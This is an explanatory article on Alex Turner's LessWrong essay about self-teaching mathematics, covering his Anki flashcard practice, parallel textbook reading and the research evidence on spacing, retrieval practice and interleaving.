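# Alex Turner's "Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching"

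## What the post says and where it came from

*Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* is an essay of advice on studying technical subjects alone. Alex Turner published it on 23 January 2021 under the name TurnTrout on LessWrong, a discussion site about human rationality and artificial intelligence. He was then a doctoral student and had spent three years reading textbooks, mostly mathematical ones, in order to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He addressed the essay to his readers, since he could not send a letter to himself in 2018. Turner is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind and seldom uses LessWrong.

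Turner makes five recommendations. The most important, he says, is to put key concepts into a spaced repetition program such as Anki and review the cards every day without fail. He also advises reading several textbooks concurrently, so that the reader has time to absorb an idea before the next chapter builds on it. He thinks finishing a whole textbook is usually a waste of time, and that readers should learn the central concepts and move on. Anyone struggling through a hard book should switch to an easier one. Lastly, he says learners should accept simplified models that are wrong in detail at first, and correct them later.

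The first recommendation uses several terms from memory research. Active recall, which researchers call retrieval practice, means bringing an answer to mind from a prompt instead of rereading it. The spacing effect is the finding that people remember material longer when they spread their practice over time than when they do the same amount at once. Spaced repetition combines the two by having the learner actively recall each item at intervals that lengthen after each success. Anki is a flashcard program that schedules each card's next review.

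Turner explains Anki's appeal by saying that a user can add a fixed number of cards every day while the average daily review time stays constant. This is nearly right. Suppose that each success multiplies a card's interval by a factor *r*. A card added *T* days ago has then come up about log *T* / log *r* times, and someone who adds *k* cards a day has about *k* log *T* / log *r* reviews on day *T*. With ten new cards a day, a first interval of one day and *r* = 2.5, that makes about 60 reviews a day after one year and about 90 after ten, if the learner never fails a card. The number of daily reviews therefore grows by only about half while the deck grows tenfold.

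### Why he began with mathematics

At the start of 2018, Turner was in the second year of his doctorate, doing research on molecules. He had just finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and had come to think that advanced AI might be a serious danger. In *Swimming Upstream*, an account he published later that year, he describes finding a notice for a summer internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. He lacked the background and had not yet read any results in AI safety.

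He applied anyway. He opened a 29-page survey of open problems and picked the one that interested him most. After about twenty minutes he had an idea, and he coded experiments to try to break it. The center accepted him. His adviser disagreed with him about how much safety work for more advanced systems mattered, so Turner found another adviser and left a paid research position with no promise of funding beyond the summer.

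The textbooks came from a reading list in a guide published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was one of the few organizations then working full time on alignment. The guide was for people who wanted to join in. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Nate Soares explained that the institute was looking for solutions in simplified settings first, which made its work look "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning." For example, probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real reasoner does. A person may know exactly how a machine works and still lack the time to deduce what it will do, and when Soares wrote, there was no formal theory of how to reason in that position. Someone who hoped to develop one would first need to learn logic and probability.

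Soares began his list with set theory, because mathematicians formalize most of their subject in it, and went on to computability, logic and probability. In the 2014 version, MIRI told readers that they could learn most of the required material just by reading the listed textbooks and papers. This gave a student with no mathematics degree and no local teacher in the field a clear place to start. It was also a comfortable place to start, and when Turner looked back on his doctorate in 2022, he counted his urge to catch up with other thinkers among his mistakes.

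The guide was becoming outdated while Turner worked through it. In March 2019 MIRI added a note saying that it had only lightly updated the text since 2015, and directed newcomers to other starting points. MIRI had therefore stopped recommending Turner's route into the field almost two years before he published his advice. His advice is about how to study, and most of it does not depend on whether that reading list was the right one.

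### A book a month

In the first months of 2018, Turner read and reviewed about one textbook a month. Writing as TurnTrout, he collected the reviews in order in *Becoming Stronger* and described them as his journey through the MIRI research guide. They begin with Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory*, followed by a standard artificial intelligence textbook, books on linear algebra and statistics, the first volume of Terence Tao's *Analysis* and an introduction to reinforcement learning. Tao's second volume and a book on computability and logic came next.

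The earliest review, *Set Up for Success* (2018), gives a fair picture of how he worked. He finished Halmos in just over a week while taking a heavy load of courses. Soares's 2013 *Book Review* of the same volume described it as about 100 pages long, dense but not difficult. Whenever Halmos began a proof, Turner tried to sketch his own before reading on, and found that some of his sketches were not rigorous enough. He spent three hours on the proof of Zorn's lemma, went to his classes, and worked it out on the bus home. He then rewrote the proof in his own notation. By the end of the book, he could read the symbols almost as fluently as the English around them. He worried that without a teacher he might be holding himself to too low a standard.

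Turner read carefully, doing the exercises, testing himself against the author's proofs and asking why each definition took the form it did. If he still forgot most of the content, lack of effort at the time is a poor explanation.

Turner had also read advice on self-teaching before he began. Soares had published *On learning difficult things* in November 2013, ten weeks into his course of reading for MIRI. He mainly advised studying with a friend, who doesn't need to know more but will make different mistakes. Soares had lost whole days to slips that another person could have corrected in seconds. He also recommended rereading. He read each chapter of a model theory textbook three times, first to follow the words and symbols, then to see what the theorems meant, and finally to see why anyone would want them. He suggested explaining the material to someone, or to a text file, and leaving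 slack in the week.

Soares wrote nothing there about scheduled review. He didn't think he was good at memorizing, and believed he would remember a theorem only if he understood why it was important. Turner's later experience suggests that understanding alone is not enough, since he too had worked at understanding. The two men are closer on the choice of books. Soares regretted starting model theory without first reading a formal logic textbook, and in the research guide he told readers to skip any book they disliked and often assigned only some of a book's chapters. Turner had that guide and still made a point of finishing whole books.

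The other adviser he names is Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote several posts on scholarship in 2011. LessWrong's *Scholarship & Learning* index includes his "The Best Textbooks on Every Subject" and "Build Small Skills in the Right Order". Turner admits that he already knew the advice to read easier textbooks but did not follow it, perhaps because he didn't recognize when it applied. He suspects his readers will do the same with his advice, and urges anyone who finds the post useful to decide immediately how and when to act on it.

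### How the reading stopped

Turner then hurt his wrists. He had been typing at length about impact measures, which score how much an AI system's actions change the world so that its designers can penalize large side effects. His wrists took two years to heal fully. He became somewhat depressed, posted less and read fewer books. When he asked himself in 2019 and 2020 why his love of textbooks had faded, the injury seemed the obvious answer.

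Late in 2020, Alex Turner reconsidered what he had gained from his reading. *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* separates implicit knowledge, such as how to write a proof or read mathematics at a reasonable speed, from explicit content, meaning definitions and theorems. He had kept the implicit knowledge, though by about the time of his injury each new book was adding little to it. He estimated that he was failing to retain 95% of the explicit content. When he returned to a graph theory textbook four months after reading a third of it, he barely recognized the material that had been new to him. Real analysis was an exception because he used it regularly in his research.

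An interview in early 2020 brought the problem home. The interviewer asked him for the integral of *x* log *x*, an exercise from high school calculus. One integrates by parts, taking log *x* as the factor to differentiate and *x* as the factor to integrate, which gives

∫ *x* log *x* d*x* = ½*x*² log *x* − ∫ ½*x* d*x* = ½*x*² log *x* − ¼*x*² + *C*.

Turner was stumped and failed the interview. He had brushed up on calculus only the previous spring and was studying algebraic topology and functional analysis at the time.

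Oddly, he had already used the remedy for other subjects. In college he had used Anki to learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days, and in 2018, while he was forgetting the mathematics, he was spending about ten minutes a day on a deck of nearly ten thousand French cards. He had never tried Anki for mathematics because he had once failed to memorize dozens of lines of pseudocode for a sorting algorithm with it. In November 2020 he began making cards for mathematics, and soon he was again reading textbooks for about an hour a day and enjoying it.

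Turner's claim that he forgot a great deal is well supported. He failed concretely in the interview, and he retained real analysis, the one subject he used steadily, as one would expect if he forgot the others through disuse. He estimated the 95% figure from impression, however. His claim that forgetting killed his enthusiasm is less certain. He reached it by introspection, having just concluded that introspection had misled him on the same question, and he suggests only that maybe some part of his mind had noticed that he was wasting time. The timing does not settle the question either. He injured his wrists in 2018 and they took two years to heal, so they would have recovered in 2020, around the time he took up Anki for mathematics. His appetite for books would therefore have returned at about that point whether the injury or the forgetting had suppressed it.

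After posting few book reviews earlier in 2019, Turner posted five between 29 December 2019 and 4 May 2020, more than one a month. They covered books on managerial judgment, topology, differential equations and functional analysis, as well as Euclid's *Elements*. He may have read some of the books earlier, and they are not all equally demanding, but the decline was evidently less steady than it sounds in the essay.

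Turner had only recently begun following his own advice when he published the essay, after three years of studying mostly in other ways. He had used Anki for mathematics for 71 days, which was enough to find that he liked it but not to show what he would remember a year later. He also recommends reading several books in parallel, which he was doing at the time, and supports this with what he calls recent personal experience.

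Turner thinks these lessons might have doubled the benefit he got from his studies, but he warns near the beginning that "good advice for past-me may not be good advice for you." His past self enjoyed mathematics, did the exercises without prompting, had years of practice with flashcards, and finished books out of thoroughness and partly to look good. His advice to leave textbooks unfinished could harm someone who already abandons every book in the second chapter.

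### How LessWrong received it

LessWrong's moderators curated the post the next day, which gave it special prominence on the site. It has since gathered about 380 points, while most of the textbook reviews in Turner's collection have between 22 and 42. Points are not a count of readers, because votes from established users weigh more, but the gap suggests that many more people wanted to know how he studied than what he had found in the books.

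LessWrong users reassessed the post two years later in the site's annual review, in which they look back at posts from an earlier year and vote on which had lasting value. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, published on 1 February 2023, users nominated 452 posts from 2021, of which 149 received at least one review, and 238 people voted. Turner's post received one review, from Alex Altair, who endorsed every recommendation except the one about spaced repetition. The post came 69th of 149, though the published ranking lists it as number 68 because it counts from zero.

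That result put the post near the middle of those reviewed, with 68 above it and 80 below. The reviewed posts were already a selected group, since two thirds of the nominated posts never got a review. Another post on spaced repetition, about using the software for seven years in a school classroom, finished sixteen places higher.

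## How to remember mathematics with flashcards

Turner's main example of what forgetting cost him is the interview in which he couldn't integrate *x* log *x*, and one reader thought it a poor example. This commenter, abstractapplic, had not used integration by parts for years and couldn't recall its formula, but solved the problem on a whiteboard anyway by guessing a function and repairing the guess. Differentiating *x*² log *x* gives

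d/d*x* (*x*² log *x*) = 2*x* log *x* + *x*,

which is twice the target plus a spare *x*. Halving it leaves *x* log *x* + ½*x*. Since ½*x* is the derivative of ¼*x*², subtracting ¼*x*² from the guess removes the unwanted term, and the integral is ½*x*² log *x* − ¼*x*² + *C*. abstractapplic agreed with Turner about flashcards in general, but thought that in this case a deep sense of what integration by parts does would have served him better.

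Integration by parts reverses the product rule for derivatives, so anyone who sees this has one fewer formula to remember. They still need the product rule and the derivative of log *x*, and they have to think of trying *x*² log *x*. abstractapplic also wasn't in an interview. Turner maintains that he did understand the method but couldn't remember it on the spot. Understanding reduces how much a person must memorize but doesn't eliminate it. A sensible card would have the learner recall which rule integration by parts reverses, and a second would give a short integral to work out.

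### Making the cards

Turner adds a card whenever he reads something and thinks "this is a cool concept!" In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* he recommends adding cards liberally and not worrying about the phrasing at first, since taste comes with practice. But in the comments he says he only makes cards from concepts he already understands, because reviewing a card helps him remember an idea, not understand it. He puts cards that come too early into a separate deck. For example, a card about ideals, which are special subsets of a ring, has to wait until he knows what a ring is. He also holds back cards that resemble ones he is still learning. Someone who meets accuracy, recall, specificity and F1 score in the same week will probably mix them up, because all four measure how well a classifier sorts things into categories.

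Turner changed his mind about what a card should look like. When a reader asked how anyone could fit advanced mathematics onto flashcards, he wrote a card for the question "what is a mathematical function?" He wanted the back to give a motivating situation, a picture, the formal definition and a reminder that a function is a fixed set of input-output pairs, not a procedure. He also showed an even longer card on the Lebesgue integral, but warned beginners not to copy it. In December 2021 he added a correction, saying that these cards had worked to some extent but were too long, and that readers should use cloze deletions a couple of sentences long. By then the great majority of his own cards were cloze deletions, and he thought he should have made them that way from the start.

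Here is the difference for the definition of a function, with a small problem to go beside the better card:

| Card | Front | Back |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | What is a mathematical function? | A motivating example, a diagram, the definition as a set of ordered pairs, the meanings of domain and range, and a note on what a function is not |
| Good | A function from *X* to *Y* pairs each element of *X* with [...] of *Y*. | exactly one element |
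| Companion problem | Pair each number *x* ≥ 0 with every *y* such that *y*² = *x*. Is this a function? | No, because 4 goes with both 2 and −2. |

The long card is bad because the learner will often forget part of it. Suppose it contains six separate facts and the learner has a 90% chance of recalling each. The chance of recalling all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Almost half the time, the learner must either fail the card and repeat the facts they remembered, or pass it and perhaps never learn the rest. One commenter faced this choice with cards much smaller than Turner's and came to dread them. Turner's failure to memorize pseudocode looks like the same problem on a larger scale.

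After a few reviews of a short cloze card, the learner may recognize the sentence and fill in the missing words without thinking about the mathematics. Turner therefore puts several example problems beside each definition, small enough to do in his head or on a scrap of paper. On his cards for pseudorandom number generators, which produce sequences that no efficient test can tell from random ones, he completes short proofs. For longer proofs he focuses on the key ideas, and for steps that must come in order he suggests an add-on that hides them in overlapping pieces. Another commenter, who had to learn all of pre-university mathematics in a year, made cards from practice problems to remember which steps to take, not the particular numbers.

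### Reviewing and marking them

Turner reviews every day and advises doing so at the same hour to avoid scrambling before bedtime. Anki users decide for themselves whether they answered correctly. *A Systematic Review of Spaced Repetition, Retrieval Practice, and Academic Performance* explains that Anki adjusts the interval before the next review based on how difficult the learner says the card was. Someone who grades too generously will therefore wait too long to see a card they barely know.

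Turner grades his reasoning rather than his wording. For example, one card asks for the gravitational force between a 0.1 kg apple and a 70 kg person one metre apart. He passes it if he gets as far as 0.1 × 70 × *G* / 1², where *G* is the gravitational constant, but reciting the answer is not enough. He usually forgives a sign error that he would have avoided on paper. He would fail a card if he thought that momentum has no direction, because he wants to penalize mistakes that he would be unlikely to correct by reflecting on his own.

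This standard suits a researcher who can look up the details later. It would not have been enough for the interview, where he had to produce a complete answer under pressure, and anyone preparing for a similar test should write some answers out in full. Marking is also more ambiguous for mathematics than for vocabulary. *Estimating time-related decline from mathematics platform logs* points out that a correct response may come from fluent recall or from rebuilding the procedure. A learner who took two minutes to rebuild an answer, as abstractapplic did with the integral, can rate the card as difficult so that it returns sooner.

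If Turner misses a card more than four times in its first week, he considers it a bad card and remakes it. Such cards usually contain too much or depend on something he hasn't properly learned.

### How long the reviews take

The earlier estimate assumed that the learner adds ten cards a day and never misses one in review. It gave about 60 reviews a day after one year, and the same model gives about 80 after three years. At Turner's average of 15.7 seconds a card, 60 reviews would take about 16 minutes and 80 about 21.

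If the learner instead misses one review in ten, and each miss sends the card back to a one-day interval, the load is nearly 90 reviews a day (23 minutes) after one year and about 120 (31 minutes) after three.

Turner's own records roughly fit the model. When he published the essay, he had made about 900 cards in 71 days, nearly 13 a day. Without misses, the model gives about 63 reviews a day at that point, and Anki was forecasting 58 for the next day. Its chart for the previous 90 days showed that he had studied on 70, for an average of 12 minutes. He had begun making mathematics cards only 71 days earlier, so he may have missed just one day since then and nearly kept to "every day without fail".

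The 12-minute average is well below Turner's own estimate of about 30 minutes a day. It includes the early weeks, when he had few cards. Anki may also record too little. A user who timed the reviews with separate software always got higher figures, and suspected that Anki counts only the time spent looking at the front of a card. In 2022 Turner reviewed on 362 of 365 days, at a recorded average of 19 minutes, and he too thought the real figure was higher. The recorded time alone comes to almost five full days over the year, not counting the hours spent writing cards, but he considered it well worth it.

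### Is the time better spent on understanding?

Adam Zerner, another LessWrong user, tried Anki during a year of full-time self-study and again while preparing for programming interviews. Each time he reviewed 100 to 200 cards fairly consistently for months, but he forgot much of the material, while he remembered other things he had never put on a card. He concluded that deep understanding was a far better use of his time, and wondered whether anyone had become very successful because of Anki, outside special cases such as medical school exams. A user who reviews mathematics and programming cards for work replied that the question is hard to answer because people who use flashcards never use only flashcards. This user said the cards help them readily recall trigonometric identities and programming syntax, and sometimes fix an intuition firmly enough to build on.

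Vladimir Nesov objected to working through a textbook with cards and notes. He recommended skimming more books, solving problems from many sources and talking to people. He thought a student should try out alternatives to a definition and see why the field settled on it, rather than memorize it. In his view, the best exercise is to reconstruct the main definitions and results of a topic one has mostly forgotten.

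Turner's experience partly supports Nesov, since the subject he retained without cards was real analysis, which he used in his research. But Turner had no such use for most of what he read, and he admits that he will probably never use much of the mathematics in his deck. Nesov also recommends both principles behind Anki, active recall and spacing, since reconstructing a half-forgotten theory means recalling it after a long gap, but he prefers larger tasks and no schedule. The two disagree only about whether small prompts at planned intervals help enough with mathematics to justify the time.

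### What experiments on mathematics have found

The evidence is better for spacing than for active recall. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) pooled experiments on mathematics learning and measured effects by Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups.

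| Comparison | Studies | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaced against massed practice, all studies | 27 | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| A few skills taught in isolation | 10 | 0.43 | 0.18 to 0.68 |
| Spacing within a course | 17 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.32 |
| Active recall against restudying | 7 | 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.44 |

An effect of 0.28 means that the average student who spaced their practice did better than about 61% of those who did it all at once. This is a useful gain for no extra practice, but it is smaller than the effect of 0.80 that Murray and colleagues cite from an earlier analysis of second-language learning. Turner's confidence in Anki came from languages. He learned Japanese characters with it, and he got an A in an advanced French class when his only studying was reviewing cards for the things he couldn't say. He should probably expect less from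 it in mathematics.

The interval for active recall includes zero, so those seven studies don't establish a benefit. The reviewers also planned to compare spaced recall with massed recall, which would have been the closest test of what Anki does. But it was unclear in most studies of spacing whether students were working from memory or looking at their notes.

In mathematics experiments, restudying often means reading worked examples, which show each step of a solution. *How do testing and test-potentiated learning versus worked example method affect* (Muzsnay, Zámbó and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment, by Yeo and Fazio, on the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of a certain number of random events. Five minutes after the lesson, people who had restudied worked examples solved new problems better than people who had practised from memory. A week later the memory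 group had caught up, and it was ahead if the practice problems had been identical. The memory group was also better at recalling facts stated in the text. Turner was forgetting definitions and theorem statements, which are facts of this sort.

Muzsnay and colleagues then ran their own comparison in an abstract algebra course for future teachers in Budapest. At the end of each practice session, 39 students spent a few minutes working on two problems without help, while 37 others watched the teacher solve the same two. The groups did equally well on the midterm and the final. Five months after the final, the researchers gave an unannounced test on the old material. After adjustment for earlier marks, the students who had solved the problems themselves averaged 20% and the others 8%. Three of 13 students in the first group scored zero, compared with 11 of 20 in the second.

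Turner would predict this pattern, in which the benefit appears only after months. But fewer than half of the original students took the last test, and an exact statistical test on the zero scores alone gives *p* ≈ 0.09. Even the better group had lost most of the material, as one would expect if nobody reviewed it after the course.

*Retrieval practice* (Muzsnay, Szabó and Szeibert, 2024) reports a related experiment on number theory. Three months after the exam, the experimental group averaged 75% and the comparison group 60%, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations. The analysis covered 42 students and left out those who scored zero and those who did excellently throughout. The comparison group also took a weekly quiz, on the previous week's lecture, so the experiment shows more about when and on what to test students than about whether to test them.

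A much larger trial, reported in the preprint *Retrieval Practice in Higher Education*, found smaller gains. Three cohorts of about 600 business students in a first-year mathematics course did weekly online exercises on randomly assigned problem sets. Practising a topic raised quiz scores on it by an estimated four to five percentage points. The benefit was largest for problems with the same structure as the practice ones and limited for problems that required students to extend an idea. Only one cohort showed a clear gain on the final exam. This is good evidence for making problem cards, but also a reason to doubt that they will prepare anyone for unfamiliar problems, which is close to what Nesov feared.

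*Adaptive Spaced Retrieval Practice in Algebra I* (Cao and Carvalho, 2025) comes closest to testing Anki itself. School students practised six topics on a schedule set by SuperMemo 2, the algorithm on which Anki's original scheduler was based, and did not get this practice for four other topics. Disappointingly, the study found no significant difference between the two sets. With only ten topics, it could easily have missed a modest benefit, but scheduled practice ought to easily beat no added practice.

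Researchers disagree about whether these techniques suit complicated material. In *Spacing and task complexity in mathematics learning*, Murray (2025) had people learn artificial procedures made of familiar steps, such as dividing by two, and varied the number of steps. Spacing helped about as much with long procedures as with short ones. In another experiment, on sorting numbers into categories, spacing made no difference, which he attributed to people confusing the categories. Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues (2026), in *Testing frequency and student achievement*, found signs that practice tests help less when the material is complex or when the alternative is also an active way of learning. Zerner and Nesov both propose active alternatives. Most experiments compare recall with reading, so they don't show whether Nesov would do better with cards than with a fresh set of problems.

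These studies also don't follow anyone for long. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, a review of spacing in real classes, found no study that tested students more than 42 days after they finished practising, while Turner hopes to keep what he learns for decades. Most of the subjects were pupils and undergraduates learning what a teacher had chosen, and none of the experiments followed adults who study alone, write their own cards and add to the deck for years.

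### Keeping the habit

A teacher also makes students turn up. In Budapest, students had to earn half the marks on the end-of-class problems to pass. Someone studying alone has to supply that discipline themselves, and some of Turner's readers didn't manage to keep reviewing their cards. Alex Altair, whose review endorsed everything in the essay except spaced repetition, had tried to take it up several times. Each time he tried to correct for what had gone wrong before, but the habit never lasted. Another reader kept giving up because reviewing felt like work and because they couldn't judge what mattered, so they turned nearly every sentence into a card.

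Turner had made well over ten thousand cards before he tried mathematics, so his experience is a poor guide to how likely a beginner is to persist. Adding fewer cards would help the reader who made one for every sentence. It might not have helped Altair, but the best-supported part of the method, spacing out review, doesn't require flashcards. At the University of Louisville, researchers spread quiz questions on each topic of a precalculus course over several weeks instead of asking them all at once. According to *Helping Students Remember*, a page from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, this raised performance by 3–5%, with larger effects on long-term retention. A person studying alone can do much the same by leaving some of each chapter's exercises undone and returning to them a few weeks later with the book closed.

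## How to choose textbooks and how much of them to read

Turner's other four lessons are about which book to start with, what to do when stuck, how many books to read at once, and when to stop reading one.

### Which book to read first

Turner argues in *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* that learning time is "superadditive" in what the learner doesn't yet know. If someone lacks two subjects, A and B, and B depends on A, then

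time to learn A and B together > time to learn A + time to learn B once A is known.

His example is a person who has never used a computer and wants to learn programming. They will learn it sooner if they first learn to operate the computer.

Turner doesn't explain why this is, but a calculation suggests a reason. Suppose a problem calls for three skills and the learner applies each correctly 70% of the time. They will solve the problem with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, and any of seven combinations of mistakes could have caused a wrong answer. If they have already mastered two of the skills, they will succeed 70% of the time, and they will know that any failure came from the third. Knowing which skill failed matters most to people who study alone, since they have no teacher to find the mistake.

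Turner uses fluid mechanics as an example. Someone who opens a university textbook may have to learn partial differential equations (which relate a quantity's rates of change in space and time), the physical laws written in that form, and the connection between those laws and real rivers or blood pressure, all at once. Turner would start instead with "some dumb book" that contains no calculus and learn Archimedes' principle, that a fluid pushes a body upwards with a force equal to the weight of the fluid the body displaces. This is enough to explain why logs float more easily than rocks. It also lets him calculate that a log with 60% of the density of water floats with 60% of its volume below the surface, because that much water weighs the same as the log.

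The learner then studies partial differential equations separately, and only afterwards turns to the physical equations. For water, the main one is the Navier-Stokes equation,

ρ(∂**v**/∂*t* + **v**·∇**v**) = −∇*p* + μ∇²**v** + ρ**g**,

where ρ is density, **v** velocity, *p* pressure, μ viscosity and **g** the acceleration due to gravity. In still water **v** is zero, so every term containing it vanishes and ∇*p* = ρ**g** remains. Pressure therefore rises by ρ*g* with each metre of depth. Now submerge a box of height *L* whose top and bottom have area *A*. The pressure on the bottom exceeds the pressure on the top by ρ*gL*, so the water pushes the box up with a net force of ρ*gLA*. Since *LA* is the volume of the box, this is the weight of the water it displaces. The learner has derived a principle they already trusted from an equation they had never seen, which is good evidence that they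 have understood the equation. Only one thing was new at each stage.

Turner supports the claim with examples but no measurements, and his inequality leaves out the time spent on the easy book. Reading the easy book first is worthwhile only if it is short or quick to read. But he is probably right that people avoid easy books because struggling through a hard textbook makes them feel sophisticated. If a reader can't say which one thing they don't understand, that is a sign the book is too hard.

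### What to do when something doesn't make sense

In 2019 Turner tried to learn some chemistry from a high school textbook, but got stuck in the second chapter, on electron shells. The chapter presented the Bohr model, in which electrons circle the nucleus at fixed distances, and acknowledged that it was wrong. Turner wanted to know why an electron, treated as a standing wave, can have only certain energies. The answer comes from quantum mechanics, which he didn't know. The knowledge in the book felt "fake" to him, and he gradually stopped going back to it without ever deciding to give up.

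He could have settled for an approximate answer. A wave that runs around a circle and meets itself must fit a whole number of wavelengths into the circumference, so 2π*r* = *n*λ. Only certain circles satisfy this, and each has its own energy. This picture is wrong too, since electrons don't travel in circles, but it gives very nearly the right energies for hydrogen. A beginner in chemistry could do without this picture, because school chemistry mostly uses the fact that shells fill up and seldom explains why.

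Turner's rule is to learn quickly, note any confusion, and clear it up later when the flashcard comes up again. Someone who doesn't use flashcards will need some other list to return to. Readers can usually put off learning why a result is true, but if they don't know what the result is, they will have trouble with the next page that uses it.

The LessWrong user adamShimi seldom had this problem, because he mostly read mathematics and computer science, which he called "additive instead of corrective". Physics students later learn that Newton's law of gravitation is an approximation, but more advanced mathematics courses don't correct the Pythagorean theorem. adamShimi is largely right, and since most of the textbooks Turner read were mathematical, this lesson would have helped him less than the others. Mathematics teachers do simplify, however. Many students first hear that a continuous function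 is one whose graph they can draw without lifting the pen. They later learn that 1/*x* is continuous wherever it is defined, although its graph is in two pieces.

### How many books to read at once

Postponing a confusion is riskier in mathematics because each chapter builds on the last. For such subjects, Turner recommends the multi-tower strategy, which gives the learner more time before the next chapter. It comes from *The Multi-Tower Study Strategy* by another LessWrong user, AllAmericanBreakfast, who compares calculus to Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a tower and stack them on top until it falls. A well-known calculus textbook defines the derivative in chapter 2 and uses the definition repeatedly in the proofs of chapter 3, so a student who only half understood it has about a week to catch up. In molecular biology, by contrast, a student can follow the chapter on cancer without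 having mastered the one on the Golgi apparatus, so they can read the whole book quickly and then revisit each chapter every week or two.

AllAmericanBreakfast's solution is to study several tower-like subjects in parallel, a little of each. Suppose a student learns one idea each weekday from calculus (C), statistics (S) or linear algebra (L), and each idea depends on the previous one in the same subject. The first week looks like this:

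| Plan | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subject | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
| Three subjects | C1 | S1 | L1 | C2 | S2 |

The gap between C1 and C2 grows from one day to three. On Thursday the student briefly reviews C1 before starting C2, and because of the spacing effect, this review helps more than it would have on Tuesday. The review is essential because without it the student has just had longer to forget C1.

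Studying subjects in parallel delays finishing some of them. If each of the three subjects has five ideas, both plans take fifteen study days. A student who takes one subject at a time finishes calculus on day 5 and statistics on day 10, while the parallel student finishes them on days 13 and 14. Both finish linear algebra on day 15. AllAmericanBreakfast accepts this delay and says the strategy is for people who want to learn several subjects. The advice for anyone who wants to learn as much as possible of one subject quickly is to "soldier through it". Turner makes a similar exception for people who need to cram.

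The advice to study three subjects at once is compatible with the warning that missing subjects take longer to learn together if the books don't depend on each other, because confusion in one then doesn't hold up the rest. AllAmericanBreakfast's own three subjects are not ideal in this respect, because much of statistics uses integration. Turner was reading a textbook on quantum computation, Evan Chen's *The Infinite Napkin* (a survey of higher mathematics), and a "ridiculously easy" physics book. He had already studied linear algebra, which quantum computation requires.

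Turner says that when he reads several books at once, he always feels he is learning something new instead of getting stuck. Another LessWrong user, Qiaochu Yuan, had given him the same advice early on, but he ignored it. Neither Turner nor AllAmericanBreakfast had compared the strategy with reading one book at a time. In a later discussion, AllAmericanBreakfast called it "an interesting hypothesis, not a settled conclusion" and suggested testing it properly by comparing an hour a day on one topic with half an hour a day on each of two, for the same total time.

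Another commenter in that discussion did almost the opposite, spending ten days every two months on a single textbook and studying 10 to 12 hours a day without internet, email or friends. It took about three days to settle into the schedule, and even a ten-minute conversation noticeably broke the momentum. The commenter forgot many of the details but felt that the overall structure and the new ways of solving problems lasted longer. The commenter ran a small business, which allowed time for this in a way that most jobs would not.

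adamShimi was uneasy about parallel reading for another reason. He thought Turner was right, but he had been trying hard to stop jumping from one thing to another, and several open books set off all his alarms. Readers with the same habit could start with two books and fixed days for each.

### What experiments on mixed practice have found

AllAmericanBreakfast supports the strategy with two papers by the psychologists Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor. In the earlier one, *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practise* (2006), college students learned to count the different orderings of a string of letters with repeats. For example, abbbcc has 6!/(3! × 2!) = 60 orderings. Some students did ten practice problems in one session, and others did five and then another five a week later. A week after their last practice, the two groups scored about the same, with 75% for the single-session group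 and 70% for the spaced group. After four weeks, the single-session group scored 32% and the spaced group scored 64%.

Everyone in that experiment practised only one kind of problem, so it tested spacing alone. *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) also tested mixing. Students learned to solve several types of problem and then practised them either one type at a time or in random order. A week later, those who had practised in random order scored about three times as high as the others.

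Mixing exercises helps because it makes students choose a method. *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer and Hartwig, 2023) gives the example of a bug that crawls 24 cm east and 7 cm north, and asks how far it is from where it started. The answer is √(24² + 7²) = 25 cm, but the question doesn't mention a triangle. A student who meets it in a set of exercises on the Pythagorean theorem knows which method to use before reading it. Similar-looking integrals can also call for different methods. Integration by parts works for *x* log *x*, while (log *x*)/*x* calls for the substitution *u* = log *x*. Turner likewise had to answer his interviewer's question without being told which chapter it came from.

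In the same chapter, Rohrer and Hartwig describe the largest early trial, which took place in 54 seventh-grade classes. For several months all the students worked through the same problems, mostly mixed in some classes and mostly grouped by type in the others. They then all did the same mixed review and took an unannounced test about a month later. The mixed group averaged 61% and the other group 38%. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that assesses education research, reviewed the trial's paper, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), and found that the trial met its standards without reservations.

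Later trials have been less impressive. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* reports preliminary results from a replication in which 813 students in 51 classes did their exercises on a digital platform. Mixed practice raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 in the original, and the result was of borderline statistical significance.

*A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues, 2023) followed fifth-grade classes in Nigeria for a school year. Pupils who did mixed practice scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on end-of-term tests, and those who had started behind gained most. On a test of the whole year's material, the mixed-practice group's lead was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.34, and its top scores were lower than the other group's. Most of the added problems came from recent lessons, and both groups had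 weekly revision classes, so their practice differed less than it would in a trial that spreads old problems over months. Even so, this is the longest of these experiments, and it gives little reason to expect lasting gains from mixing alone.

None of these students was reading three textbooks. Someone studying calculus, statistics and linear algebra at once still does the calculus exercises right after the calculus section, and those exercises usually all need the method just explained. Rohrer and Hartwig cite a count of the problems in six widely used seventh-grade textbooks, where 55% to 86% could be solved with the same strategy as the previous problem. Changing books the next day spaces out the calculus practice but doesn't make the reader choose between methods. The experiments on spacing therefore support the multi-tower strategy somewhat, provided the reader reviews, but those on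 mixing support it very little.

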